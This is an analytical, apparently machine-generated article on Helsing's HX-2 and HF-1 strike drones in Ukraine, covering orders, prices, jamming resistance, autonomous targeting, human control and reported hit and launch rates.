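# The Helsing HX-2 strike drone and its use in Ukraine

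## How Helsing moved from software to drones for Ukraine

The HX-2 is an electric strike drone that the German company Helsing unveiled on 2 December 2024. Helsing gives its range as up to 100 km. Ukrainian units fly it against Russian forces, the German government pays for Ukraine's supply, and the German army has ordered some for itself. Helsing produced an earlier, simpler strike drone, the plywood HF-1, with a Ukrainian partner. Much of the confusion about how many HX-2s Ukraine has ordered and received comes from mixing up the two drones.

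Both are loitering munitions, drones with a warhead that can circle over an area until an operator chooses a target, and that destroy themselves in striking it. Newspapers often call them kamikaze drones. The German tabloid Bild called the HF-1 a "mini-Taurus", after Germany's Taurus cruise missile, but Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*, an account of a July 2025 press day at Helsing's headquarters, corrects the label. A cruise missile costs far more, carries a far bigger warhead and usually flies fast towards a target that planners chose before launch. A loitering munition is slow and light, but its operator can pick the target, change it or call off the attack while the drone is in the air. Small first-person-view drones are cheaper still. A pilot steers one by live video all the way to impact, usually over a much shorter distance, and a radio-controlled one is effectively lost when the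 video stops.

Drone operators in Ukraine often lose their video feed to electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt an enemy's communications, navigation or sensors. The form that matters most to drone crews is jamming, which drowns out a radio signal. Russian jammers target both the link between drone and operator and the signals of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. BNN Bloomberg's *AI startup Helsing is now making attack drones for Europe* (2024) describes this jamming as a major difficulty of the war. The defender has an advantage because a drone nearing its target may be tens of kilometres from its operator and very close to the jammer, and satellite signals are faint by the time they reach the ground.

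Onboard software can make a drone less dependent on satellite navigation and its radio link, which gave a software company something to sell. A drone that can work out its position from a camera and a stored map does not need satellites to navigate. If it can also keep a target in view after the operator has chosen it, it does not need the radio link for the last stretch of the flight.

### From radar images to strike drones

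Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in Munich in March 2021. Reil had run a computer games company, Scherf had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and had worked in the German defence ministry, and Köhler was a machine-learning engineer. They set out to write software for other firms' weapons, including artillery and helicopters. The company was less than a year old when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

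Helsing's first work for Ukraine was on a project to process large volumes of satellite radar imagery with artificial intelligence. Scherf told Ukrinform that the company joined at Ukraine's request and automated part of the work. Around the beginning of 2024, Helsing was looking at ways to make artillery more accurate, but its Ukrainian partners first wanted strike drones that could reach 40 to 100 km, beyond the range of ordinary artillery, and survive heavy electronic warfare.

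On 24 February 2024 Scherf and Alexander Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, signed a memorandum of understanding. Its purpose, according to the ministry's *AI in Ukrainian-made drones*, was to strengthen Ukrainian defence technology, including by putting artificial intelligence into drones made in Ukraine. The ministry's text does not specify a model, quantity or price. At that point the plan was still to put Helsing software in other manufacturers' aircraft. Resistance to GNSS jamming was one of the government's main requirements, according to an unnamed source in Rozouvan's *Ukraine and Helsing expand AI co-operation development*, a report for the defence publisher Janes.

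Scherf says Helsing later moved into hardware because users wanted its software faster than the company could fit it into existing weapons. Helsing sells drones, so it has an interest in giving this account. But the order of events supports it, since Helsing put its software into a Ukrainian airframe before bringing out an aircraft of its own.

### The HF-1 order

Helsing created the HF-1 by adding its software to an existing Ukrainian flying-wing drone made by Terminal Autonomy. Rozouvan writes in *Germany sends more UAVs to Ukraine* that Ukrainian companies produced the airframe, while Helsing developed the electronics and artificial intelligence. Helsing said that the Ukrainian government had certified the drone as resistant to GPS jamming. A German defence ministry spokesperson confirmed to BNN Bloomberg that Ukraine had tested and certified the HF-1s, but would not describe the tests.

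Helsing received an order for 4,000 HF-1 drones for Ukraine. Kyiv Independent's *German company to manufacture 6,000 AI-powered drones for Ukraine* dates the company's commitment to November 2024. *Helsing scales up HX-2 strike drones production for Ukraine* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that Germany pays for the contract and Ukraine's defence ministry oversees it. The German government listed 600 HF-1s in its military aid update of 14 January 2025. Simon Brünjes, the Helsing manager responsible for drones and for operations in Ukraine, told journalists in Munich that 1,950 had been delivered by July 2025.

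In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on an internal German defence ministry presentation from the previous November. According to Kyiv Post's summary, Helsing had delivered about half of the 4,000 drones, and some 40% of those delivered were still in Ukraine's inventory. If the 40% applies to Brünjes's figure of 1,950, about 780 HF-1s were in storage and about 1,170 had gone out to units. Helsing said it was unaware of the presentation, and a ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved it, so the 40% is only an official's working figure. The delivered share was "nearly half" in July and still "about half" in November, which suggests that HF-1 deliveries had all but stopped. Although a stockpile can have innocent causes, such as a shortage of trained crews, an army that badly wanted more HF-1s would probably not have left so many in storage.

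The presentation also recorded that the parties were converting the contract so that Helsing would supply HX-2s in place of the remaining HF-1s. Helsing says the contract had provided for the switch from the beginning. Odessa Journal's *Helsing boosts Ukraine's defense with delivery of 1,950 AI loitering munitions* quotes Brünjes as saying in July that another 2,050 drones were to come. He did not specify the model, so his statement fits either account.

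This history explains why the first 4,000 drones are often wrongly described as HX-2s. In the French text of its February 2025 announcement, Helsing (2025) said the earlier order was for 4,000 HF-1s, and the 1,950 that Brünjes counted were all HF-1s. bb.lv's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026) describes the 4,000 as a mixture of HF-1s and HX-2s. Ukraine should end up with that mixture if the conversion goes through, but the description is misleading about what it had received by mid-2025.

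### The price of an HF-1, and of a hit

Bloomberg had reported criticism of the HF-1's price earlier, in April 2025. Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones* gives the main figures. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a Ukrainian soldier, put the price of an HF-1 at €16,700, which he thought absurd for a plywood aircraft when a similar drone cost no more than €2,200. Terminal Autonomy had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. If both HF-1 prices are right, Helsing's additions accounted for about nine-tenths of the price. Ukrainian soldiers also complained that cheaper drones had better software.

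Brünjes would not give the real price, but said it was lower than Karpiuk claimed and that the German and Ukrainian defence ministries had found that Helsing's pricing met their standards. He added that drones with Helsing software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their own cost, a maximum that does not indicate the average. Maksym Sheremet, founder of the Kyiv drone laboratory Dronarnia, defended Helsing, telling Bloomberg that its software had problems but was by then working really well, at distances of up to 75 km.

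Whether €16,700 is too much depends on how often the drone hits. At Karpiuk's prices, the HF-1 costs about 7.6 times as much as the €2,200 drone, so it would have to hit about 7.6 times as often to cost the same per hit. If the cheaper drone hits more than about 13% of the time, the HF-1 would cost more per hit even if it never missed.

A year later, DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) quoted a senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, on the HF-1's hit rate. He said that the drone had performed poorly at first, that Helsing had improved it in response to feedback, and that it had since hit more than 50% of targets in the Pokrovsk sector. At a 50% hit rate and a price of €16,700, each hit costs €33,400. The cheap drone would cost the same per hit at a hit rate of 6.6%. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks*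 (2026) mentions effective hit rates as low as 10% for most drones early in the war. At 10%, the cheap drone costs €22,000 per hit. To match that, an HF-1 that hits half the time would have to cost €11,000.

So even the improved HF-1 looks expensive at the critic's own prices, though by a smaller margin than the prices alone suggest. The calculation assumes that the cheap drone can reach the same targets through the same jamming, and it leaves out the value of the crew's time and of the target. Karpyuk's 50% is one sergeant's figure for one stretch of front, and he did not explain whether it includes drones that failed to launch.

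Karpiuk and Karpyuk are plausibly the same man, who changed his mind, but this is unconfirmed. The first names match, and the two spellings are ordinary transliterations of the same Ukrainian surname. In July 2025, Brünjes also spoke of an unnamed person who had been "quite critical in February" and had since changed their mind. However, Militarnyi calls the critic an officer, while DW describes a senior sergeant, and neither outlet connects the two.

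### The 6,000 HX-2s

On 13 February 2025 Helsing (2025) announced a new order to produce 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine, on top of the earlier 4,000 drones. In the English version, which IBTimes' *German Firm To Build 6,000 More AI Attack Drones For Ukraine* quotes, Scherf spoke of "additional orders from Ukraine". The German defence ministry, which would be expected to pay, said at the time that it had not committed to such an order. According to Militarnyi, it would finance the purchase only after Helsing had met all the basic conditions. The 6,000 is therefore an announced figure, and the implied total of 10,000 Helsing drones bought by Ukraine goes beyond what the German government has confirmed.

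The HX-2 was not ready for mass delivery in July 2025. According to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, Brünjes said that month that the HX-2s in Ukraine were there for qualification, the tests a weapon must pass before an army may put it into service. He expected the tests to finish within weeks. 24 Канал's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України*, a Ukrainian-language summary of a New York Times factory visit, dates the start of HX-2 deliveries to the end of 2024. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the first drones delivered were for testing.

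In January 2026, replying to Bloomberg's report that Ukraine was holding off on new orders, Helsing (2026) said that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for frontline use and was receiving "several hundred drones per month". It also said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2, and that the unit which had tested it wanted over 1,000 more, but these requests were not contracts. According to bb.lv, Helsing said new orders would follow once it had fulfilled the existing one. The HX-2s arriving in early 2026 were therefore most likely from the second half of the 2024 contract, not the first of the 6,000. At 400 a month, delivering the remaining 2,050 would have taken until about June. It is unclear which contract has covered deliveries since then.

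Later figures are larger and vaguer. In July 2026 Helsing said that thousands of HX-2s were at the front, in a press release reprinted in sUAS News' *Helsing Expands U.S. Market* (2026). Earlier that month, however, DW had published a company statement that too few had flown there for a fundamental assessment of the drone's wartime performance. Both can be true if most of the drones had reached units but not yet flown. In October an unnamed industry source said that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026). Analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express found that number hard to check against independent sources, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход*. All these claims come from Helsing or someone in the industry, but they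 are at least possible, since a monthly rate of several hundred drones would allow for deliveries in the low thousands by the autumn.

Slightly more is known about the HX-2's price than the HF-1's. 24 Канал puts it at about €17,500, so 6,000 would cost roughly €105 million. Scherf said in 2025 that Helsing was making no profit on the HX-2s for Ukraine and wanted to undercut the Lancet, the comparable Russian drone.

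### Factories and output

Helsing builds the HX-2 at a plant in southern Germany whose location it keeps secret. When it opened the plant in February 2025, it claimed an initial capacity of 1,000 drones a month. Five months later Brünjes put it at 450, with room to grow to 1,000, and said a planned second plant would raise the total to 2,500, according to Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*. The 6,000 drones would take more than 13 months to build at 450 a month, or six months at 1,000. In January 2026 Helsing said it had significantly expanded capacity but gave no number. The New York Times found about 100 people working at the plant in July 2026, many of them from the German car industry, and company representatives said they could dismantle the plant and move it within a day.

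Helsing also plans to make drones in other countries. In December 2024 a spokesperson told Janes that Britain could produce tens of thousands a year, though talks with partners were continuing. The West Virginia plant that Helsing announced in July 2026 should make more than 2,000 HX-2s a month once it is fully running. Demand at the front is already on that scale. By 24 Канал's count, Ukrainian forces launched over 10,000 of one American-made loitering munition, the Hornet, in the three summer months of 2026. That is more than 3,300 a month, over three times the output Helsing has claimed for its German plant.

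## How the HX-2 flies, finds a target and copes with jamming

The HX-2 is 1.12 m long and weighs 12 kg. Its body resembles a small guided missile, with four large wings in an X towards the front, four smaller fins in another X at the tail, and four electric motors. Brünjes said in July 2025 that the payload weighed 4 kg, while Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine* gives 4.5 kg. By either figure, the warhead makes up a third of the drone's weight or slightly more. Helsing offers anti-tank, anti-structure and multi-purpose warheads.

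Helsing lists a top speed of 220 km/h and a range of up to 100 km for the HX-2. Shephard Media and heise online's *Swarm formation* both put the top speed at 250 km/h, and UNITED24 Media mentions Ukrainian reports of 250 km/h and a range of 120 km. No public measurement confirms any of these figures. According to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, 220 km/h is the maximum during the final approach, so the drone presumably cruises more slowly. Even at a constant 220 km/h, a 100 km flight would take 27 minutes, long enough for a target to drive away or the weather to change.

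Shephard Media and Militarnyi's *Adaptation of German HX-2 Drone for Launch From Maritime Platforms* (2026) place the HX-2's motors at the rear, and Calibre Defence specifies the tips of the tail fins. Karpyuk, the senior sergeant who gave the HF-1's hit rate, told DW that the drone has "four forward-facing motors", unlike the Russian Lancet, whose single motor pushes from behind. He was probably describing the direction they face, since a motor on a tail fin can still point forwards and pull. heise online is wrong to call the HX-2 a "quadrocopter", because it gets its lift from wings rather than rotors.

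Brünjes said the X-shaped wings allow much tighter manoeuvres than the HF-1's flying wing. A Ukrainian commander with the call sign Black, whose crew has flown both drones, says the HX-2 is fast and agile and that the Russians find it harder to shoot down.

Ukrainian crews launch the HX-2 from a catapult. Helsing also has a reusable launch box for the same aircraft, which fits on a vehicle and ejects the drone with compressed air. In May 2026, Helsing launched an HX-2 from a landing craft off Plymouth. The headline of Rozouvan's October 2026 report on Ukrainian demand calls the drone the "HX-2 LT", but the rest of the report calls it the HX-2. No one has publicly explained the letters, and no other publication appears to use them, so LT may denote a separate version or only be a label for the drones that Ukraine receives.

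### From launch to impact

Most strike drones in Ukraine need a pilot to steer them throughout the flight. In the mission Köhler describes in UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, software flies the drone, and the operator only orders the launch and confirms the target once the drone has found it.

Someone else, usually the pilot of a reconnaissance drone, finds the target before the mission starts. The crew then sends the HX-2 coordinates and a short description, such as a main battle tank in position, through a ground station that runs Altra, Helsing's reconnaissance and strike software. Rozouvan (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, lists the station's functions as uploading a mission, taking control of a drone and designating a target. The drone must connect to the ground station before launch, and Karpyuk says this sometimes fails. Russian jamming is least likely to be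 the cause at this point, because the drone is still beside its crew and far from the enemy's transmitters.

If jammers block GNSS on the way to the target area, the HX-2 can use its downward-facing camera to find its position. Its software compares hundreds of features on the ground with a digital map stored on board. Radio jamming cannot alter the camera's images. According to heise online, the Taurus cruise missile has comparable software, which gives the "mini-Taurus" nickname some basis.

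But the camera needs a view of the ground. Calibre Defence says the method works in daylight and in limited visibility, and does not mention night. DW's reporter watched Black's crew choose a day for its clear forecast, launch the drone on the second attempt and then abort the flight when the sky clouded over and the pilot had trouble navigating. This was only one flight, and DW does not say that the camera navigation was at fault, but low cloud would stop it from working. GNSS signals pass through cloud, but where the Russians jam them, a crew with HX-2s may have to wait for better weather.

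Once it arrives, the drone searches for the object in the target report. Automatic target recognition software detects and classifies what the camera sees, taking the surroundings into account. Black says his crew normally flies towards a target that reconnaissance pilots have pointed out, but the HX-2 can also identify targets independently. It cannot distinguish a destroyed target, such as a burnt-out truck, from an intact one, so the crew may use a second HX-2 on a wreck unless the pilot notices the damage or a reconnaissance drone shows it.

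Black's account is hard to reconcile with what Brünjes told journalists a year earlier. According to Fiorenza, Brünjes said that Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. Ukraine may have changed its mind, or Brünjes may have meant only that the drone would not be allowed to attack a recognised target without a pilot's approval, which would fit Black's account. Some of the drones may not have had the function, since, according to Kyiv Post, the German defence ministry presentation of November 2025 recorded that Helsing's deliveries lacked the AI components for navigation, target acquisition and terminal guidance.

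The pilot then looks at the target the software has proposed and confirms or rejects it. This step needs a radio link in both directions, because the picture has to reach the pilot and the answer has to reach the drone. Jamming can cut the link in either direction, and onboard software cannot make up for the loss without taking over the pilot's decision.

Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of an investigation by the German newspaper Die Welt, mentions unstable video, limited target acquisition and a rigid touch control that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. When the video keeps breaking up, a pilot has to fly closer or circle for another look, which gives the people below more time to react.

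After confirmation, the drone flies without a pilot. Its software keeps the target in the camera's view and steers the drone into it, which a first-person-view pilot has to do by hand. Köhler says the last three seconds decide whether the drone hits. At 220 km/h it covers about 180 m in that time. It has to allow for a moving target and for wind near the ground that differs from the wind higher up, and it has no time to correct a mistake.

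Köhler says calibrating a system for this takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights. Helsing had destroyed about 30 drones a week for roughly two years, some 3,100 in all. It feeds data from those flights into a simulator so it can do much of the work without flying.

By this stage the drone needs neither satellites nor its operator, so radio jamming matters much less and smoke is the greater problem. In Köhler's example, a vehicle's crew sees the HX-2 coming and fires smoke grenades, and the drone misses because it cannot follow the vehicle's movements. Köhler said Helsing would like later software to let the drone break off and attack again when the smoke clears, and to pick out the weakest point on a tank.

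### What "jamming resistance" covers

When Helsing (2024) unveiled the HX-2, it said the onboard AI enabled "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance". The company's website called the drone "immune to hostile electronic warfare", according to TWZ's *AI-Enabled HX-2 Kamikaze Drones Now In Production For Ukraine*. Black, however, told DW that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare.

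Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by resistance to jamming. A drone may be able to fly without GNSS, hold an operator-confirmed target after the link is lost, or keep the link working despite jamming. An HX-2 could do the first two and still lose its link.

The claim that the HX-2 can operate without GNSS is the best supported. The HF-1 has Ukrainian certification, and according to Calibre Defence the HX-2 uses the same software. Helsing also told Janes that the HX-2 hit its targets without a GNSS signal in a Portuguese trial. Most of this evidence comes from Helsing itself, but the method is sensible, and its main weakness is poor visibility, which has little to do with jamming.

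It is also plausible that the drone can hold a confirmed target without a link, but there is less public evidence for this. Helsing has shown videos of HF-1s hitting still and moving targets, but it chose which videos to show, and they do not reveal whether the link had failed. It would be useful to know what share of drones still hit their targets after losing contact, but nobody has published that figure.

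The HX-2's weakest point appears to be its link to the operator. Three of Bloomberg's sources said that jamming near the front repeatedly disrupted contact between Helsing's drones and their operators, according to RBC-Ukraine. Black did not say which kind of electronic warfare he meant, but he probably meant jamming of this link. An industry source told Janes that the HX-2 does not use Starlink, which appeals to units in places where Starlink is unavailable. The drone still needs some other radio link, and Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) notes that Helsing has not published the frequencies.

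Helsing's website bases its claim that the HX-2 is immune to jamming on the drone's "ability to search for, re-identify, and engage targets, even without a signal". Rozouvan, in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*, takes this to mean that an HX-2 that has lost its data connection could still look for a target, identify it and attack. Helsing's wording does not promise that the link itself will survive jamming.

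Helsing's promise of "full" resistance to jamming conflicts in some cases with its other promise, that a human decides. If the link fails after the pilot has confirmed the target, the drone can still complete the attack. If the link fails earlier, the drone may find the right tank but be unable to get approval. It can then wait for the link to return, give up, or attack without approval, and Helsing has not said publicly which it does. If it waits or gives up, a jammer can stop the attack by cutting the link early enough, so the resistance is not "full". If it attacks, it does so without human confirmation.

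A more generous reading is that the HX-2 needs only a brief connection, long enough to send a picture and get an answer. The website also describes the drone as working without "a continuous data connection". This is probably the fairest description of what Helsing has built, and it would be a real advantage over a first-person-view drone. Army Recognition similarly concludes that the HX-2 moves part of the guidance from the operator and the radio link to onboard software, and that bad weather, camouflage, decoys and smoke can still interfere with it.

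Helsing sounded more modest by July 2026, when it told DW that it was still adapting the HX-2 to conditions at the front, particularly Russia's constantly changing electronic warfare. This implies that the drone is not immune to it.

### Swarms under Altra

Helsing said in its launch announcement that a single operator can control several HX-2s as a swarm using the company's Altra software. Altra combines live data from reconnaissance drones, spotters and other sources on one display, and suggests which weapon to use against each target. Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform* says an operator can direct swarms to strike at a set time, or to arrive in greater numbers than the defenders can handle at once.

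"Swarm" can mean that one person supervises several drones, each flying its own mission against its own target, or that the drones communicate in flight and divide the work among themselves. Helsing's *Europe’s tech leaders join forces for sovereign control of drone swarms* (2025) uses the second, more demanding meaning, with drones that "communicate and synchronise between themselves", and reports that military experts see this as the next step in battlefield autonomy. It also announced that Helsing and the Danish software firm Systematic would be able to deliver the capability together. Helsing was therefore still describing this kind of swarming as a future capability nine months after it had introduced the HX-2 as "swarm-capable".

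Under the plan, Altra would draw up the swarm's mission, ground teams would prepare and launch the drones, and the drones would process their sensor data and send it to commanders through Systematic's SitaWare software. Scherf summed up the aim as "less operators and more drones". Helsing product director Maxwell Adams told Janes that missions could go ten times faster than when one operator flies one drone and reviews the pictures afterwards. Helsing also advertises Altra as a "10x force multiplier", but Barone (2026) writes in *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* that such gains are difficult to verify from public information.

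There is no public evidence that anyone has flown HX-2s as a swarm, in a trial or in combat. The swarm picture that Helsing released with the drone was a computer rendering. Scherf said in Breaking Defense's *Helsing, Systematic partner on AI enabled swarm capabilities for European recon strikes* (2025) that Helsing and Systematic were already working together on Project ASGARD, a British programme to improve the army's targeting and strikes, and had integrated their systems in "a couple" of other countries. This shows that armies are using or trying out the software, but not that it has controlled a swarm of HX-2s.

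Companies that have run a successful swarm test tend to announce it, though some tests may be secret. Auterion, another maker of drone software, did so in January 2026, when a single operator at a range in Florida sent three drones with live warheads against three targets (Prus, 2026, *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*). Helsing has publicised much smaller achievements, including the launch from a boat.

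At the front, one drone still needs several people. Black's team had four for one HX-2: a pilot, a navigator, a technician and an electrician. Swarming would not remove all of that work, since somebody would still have to attach each drone's wings and load it onto the catapult. It would also make two of the weaknesses above more serious. One operator would have to confirm several targets, perhaps within seconds of each other, over links that jammers can cut. And because the drones cannot recognise a wreck, the second and third could easily attack a vehicle that the first had already destroyed, unless Altra or a reconnaissance drone kept track of the hits.

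### Who decides on the strike

In discussions of autonomous weapons, a weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot attack until a person approves. One with a human "on the loop" can attack by itself while a person watches and is able to stop it.

Helsing promises on its website that a human operator "stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions". According to UAS Vision, the company sees the HX-2 as a weapon with an operator on the loop. Yet in the mission Köhler describes, the drone attacks only after the operator has confirmed the target, which is human-in-the-loop control by the usual definition. Black describes the same procedure from the front. The practice, as publicly described, is therefore stricter than Helsing's promise, which would also allow an HX-2 to choose and attack a target while its operator only watched.

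It is also unclear how much control the pilot keeps after confirming a target. If jamming then cuts the link, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target, or when the software loses the right vehicle and fixes on another. Helsing presents the ability to carry on without a link as a strength, and militarily it is one. But it has not said whether a crew can set the drone to break off if the link is lost, or how long before impact the pilot may give approval. At 220 km/h the drone takes about 16 seconds to fly a kilometre, so a pilot who confirms a target when the drone is 2 km from it could be out of contact for the last half-minute.

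Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, and one fired at long range can be in the air for over a minute. But a shell goes where the gunners aimed it, while an HX-2 goes after whatever its software identifies as the target and can hit the wrong thing if that identification is wrong.

*German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that some arms-control researchers have raised concerns about autonomous targeting in loitering munitions. heise online mentions critics of the HX-2 who say that AI has long since undermined human agency in such weapons. That criticism can hold even if a person approves every strike. A tired pilot with a poor picture and a few seconds to decide may get used to accepting whatever the software proposes, and approval is then little check on the software. How serious this is with the HX-2 would depend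 on how often pilots refuse a proposed target, and there are no public figures on that.

Helsing answers that a company founded in democratic countries has a special duty to act responsibly, and that enforcing human control takes conviction and technological leadership when adversaries are "taking shortcuts". It has also built a simulator for HX-2 operators, which it showed at a trade fair in Nuremberg in 2026. Barone says the simulator is meant to teach operators the system's limitations and keep engagements under human control, and that it can reproduce heavy jamming and bad weather. Such training could make pilots less likely to approve too readily, but Helsing has not published any results.

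Calibre Defence reports that Helsing could technically let the HX-2's AI decide whether to attack, but leaves that decision to humans for ethical reasons and because Western armed forces demand it. Helsing also says it can update the drone's software wirelessly. If the company or a customer changed its mind, an update could presumably let the same drone attack without human confirmation, without any visible change to the aircraft.

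## How the HX-2 has performed in Ukraine

Brünjes said in July 2025 that the HX-2 would soon finish its qualification in Ukraine, but the only combat use he counted was of the HF-1. Ukrainian forces had used "several hundred" HF-1s by then, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025). The article also describes Ukrainian pilots flying the HX-2 against Russian targets, which looks like the common confusion between the two drones.

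Approval probably took longer than Brünjes expected. Ukrainian soldiers tested the drone at the front later in 2025. In January 2026, Helsing said Ukraine had approved it after those tests, though it did not say when. But Brünjes may have meant an earlier, more basic round of testing.

### The 14th Regiment's tests

Only 25% of the HX-2s launched successfully when Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit, tested them at the front, according to an internal German presentation dated 20 November 2025, which Bloomberg reported on 19 January 2026. This is the earliest figure from the front. According to Kutielieva and Balachuk in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, the presentation was compiled by a unit reporting to General Gunter Schneider, head of the German defence ministry's armed forces department. Militarnyi gives the same percentage but names the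 Ukrainian unit as the 1st Separate Center for Unmanned Aviation Systems. This is more likely to be another name for the same unit than a sign of a second test with an identical result.

The 25% launch success rate has circulated without the number of launches it is based on. One success in four attempts could easily be bad luck, but ten in 40 is much less likely to be. It is also unclear whether a drone that flew on the second try counted as a success.

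Three people told Bloomberg that the catapult had mechanical problems. If so, the launch rate is weak evidence of how well the drone navigates or aims, and engineers can probably fix a catapult faster than guidance software. A failed launch also endangers the crew, who have to go back into the open to try again while Russian drones patrol overhead.

Espreso attributes the complaints about jammed radio links to all five people Bloomberg spoke to, while other accounts attribute them to three. In both versions, the complaints are about Helsing's drones in general, so some may be about the HF-1 rather than the HX-2.

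The missing software makes the tests harder to interpret. Espreso writes that the drones did not have all of the promised AI features installed, which suggests that they had some. Kyiv Post writes that they "lacked all the AI components necessary", which could mean that they had none. Either way, the regiment was testing an unfinished product, which is a reason not to judge the later HX-2 by these results. But it also means that Helsing had sent drones to the front without some or all of the features that were supposed to justify buying them.

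### The reported pause and Helsing's reply

Bloomberg wrote that Ukraine was "holding off" on new orders. According to the presentation and two of the sources, the setbacks had reduced demand, and Germany did not plan a follow-up order until Ukraine showed interest. Some outlets described this as a suspension. But nobody reported that Ukraine had cancelled a contract or refused deliveries, and Helsing said it was delivering several hundred drones a month. Ukraine could still accept the drones already on order while holding off on new ones.

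Germany's defence ministry did not dispute the 25% figure. A spokeswoman said such test series are meant to let companies try their systems under various conditions. Nobody in the ministry's management had checked or approved the document, which is a reason for some caution, but the figure could still be right. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to discuss classified information.

In its reply to Bloomberg, Helsing rejected the claim that HX-2s often failed at take-off. It called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" and said it was too early to draw conclusions about the drone's performance at the front. A spokesperson later described Bloomberg's main source as "unapproved and unverified", according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*.

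Helsing has not published its own launch rate, and its public statement of 19 January does not mention launches. A hit rate for "flights" does not show how many launches succeeded, because it excludes drones that never left the catapult. The first flights could have gone well even if three in four launches failed.

In its statement, Helsing relies more on demand, above all the testing unit's request for over 1,000 more drones. It also says the HX-2 is now in the Ukrainian army's central ordering system. The Defense Post reports that the army had already ordered the 1,000 drones, but Helsing says only that they were "requested". Germany pays for the drones, so requesting them costs a Ukrainian unit very little. Still, soldiers would be unlikely to ask for 1,000 of them if they thought the HX-2 was useless. If the unit was the 14th Regiment, which Helsing does not confirm, its crews presumably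 thought the launch problems could be fixed.

The pause may have lasted for some time. After exercises in Lithuania that ended on 19 May 2026, razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* still described Ukraine's orders as frozen. The outlet is minor and may only have been repeating the January news. But when Helsing has since claimed that the drone is popular in Ukraine, it has cited deliveries, missions and requests, not a new contract.

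### Five hits in 14

The German newspaper Die Welt then reported that the HX-2 had hit its target in five of 14 cases (35.7%), citing a Ukrainian document that the German defence ministry had received. According to Militarnyi's summary, the failures were mostly due to systemic faults, such as the unstable video and rigid touch control, rather than Russian air defence. DW says Die Welt also quoted soldiers fighting in eastern Ukraine and reported that many drones were unfit to fly or crashed shortly after take-off.

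Fourteen cases are very few. One more hit would have raised the rate to 43%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 29%. A Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, shows how little the figure pins down. For a hit rate *p* in *n* cases, its limits are

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

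where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 5/14 and *n* = 14, this comes to (0.494 ± 0.286)/1.274, or about 16% to 61%. So the result fits a drone that misses five times out of six, and it also fits one that hits more often than not.

Even this range assumes that the 14 cases were independent and had the same chance of success. If several drones shared a faulty part or flew on the same cloudy day, the 14 cases contain less information than 14 independent trials would, so the true uncertainty is wider.

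Die Welt's and Bloomberg's figures can't be reliably combined into an overall hit rate, because the reports don't establish that all 14 cases were successful launches or that the two figures come from comparable tests. If both were true, and a quarter of drones launch and 35.7% of those hit, about 9% of attempts would end in a hit, or one in 11.

The 25% launch rate and the five hits in 14 cannot describe the same attempts, because five hits require at least five launches, or about 36% of 14. Either the 14 exclude failed launches, in which case a 25% launch rate would imply about 56 attempts, or they come from tests in which the catapult worked better.

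The difference affects the price of a hit. At €17,500 per drone, five hits from 14 drones cost €49,000 each. If Ukraine had used up 56 drones to get the same five hits, each would have cost €196,000. The true figure would lie between the two if crews could recover and reuse most of the drones that failed to launch.

### A crew near Pokrovsk

By early March 2026, Russians were complaining about the drone. *Russia Complains German AI-Powered HX-2 Drones Are Now Hunting Targets*, by Litnarovych, reports that a Russian Telegram channel published photographs of debris that appeared to come from an HX-2. Russian sources said the drones were hitting repair crews and "road network installation teams" some way behind the front. The latter are probably soldiers hanging anti-drone nets over roads. The article appeared in UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-owned outlet, but the complaints are Russian,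 and Russian soldiers have no obvious reason to promote a German drone. The complaints are therefore decent evidence that some HX-2s were reaching the Russian rear. They do not help establish the hit rate, because the Russians would not see drones that never took off.

DW's reporter watched Black's crew on a mission near Pokrovsk. The article appeared on 3 July, but a photo caption dates the testing to March. The crew had to hit Russian supply routes several dozen kilometres inside the occupied part of the Donetsk region, and waited a few hours for the order to launch.

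The motor did not start on the first attempt. The drone took off on the second, but the crew later aborted the flight under cloud. On their next deployment, without the reporter, they hit a truck. They showed DW a reconnaissance drone's video of the strike and attributed the success to better weather.

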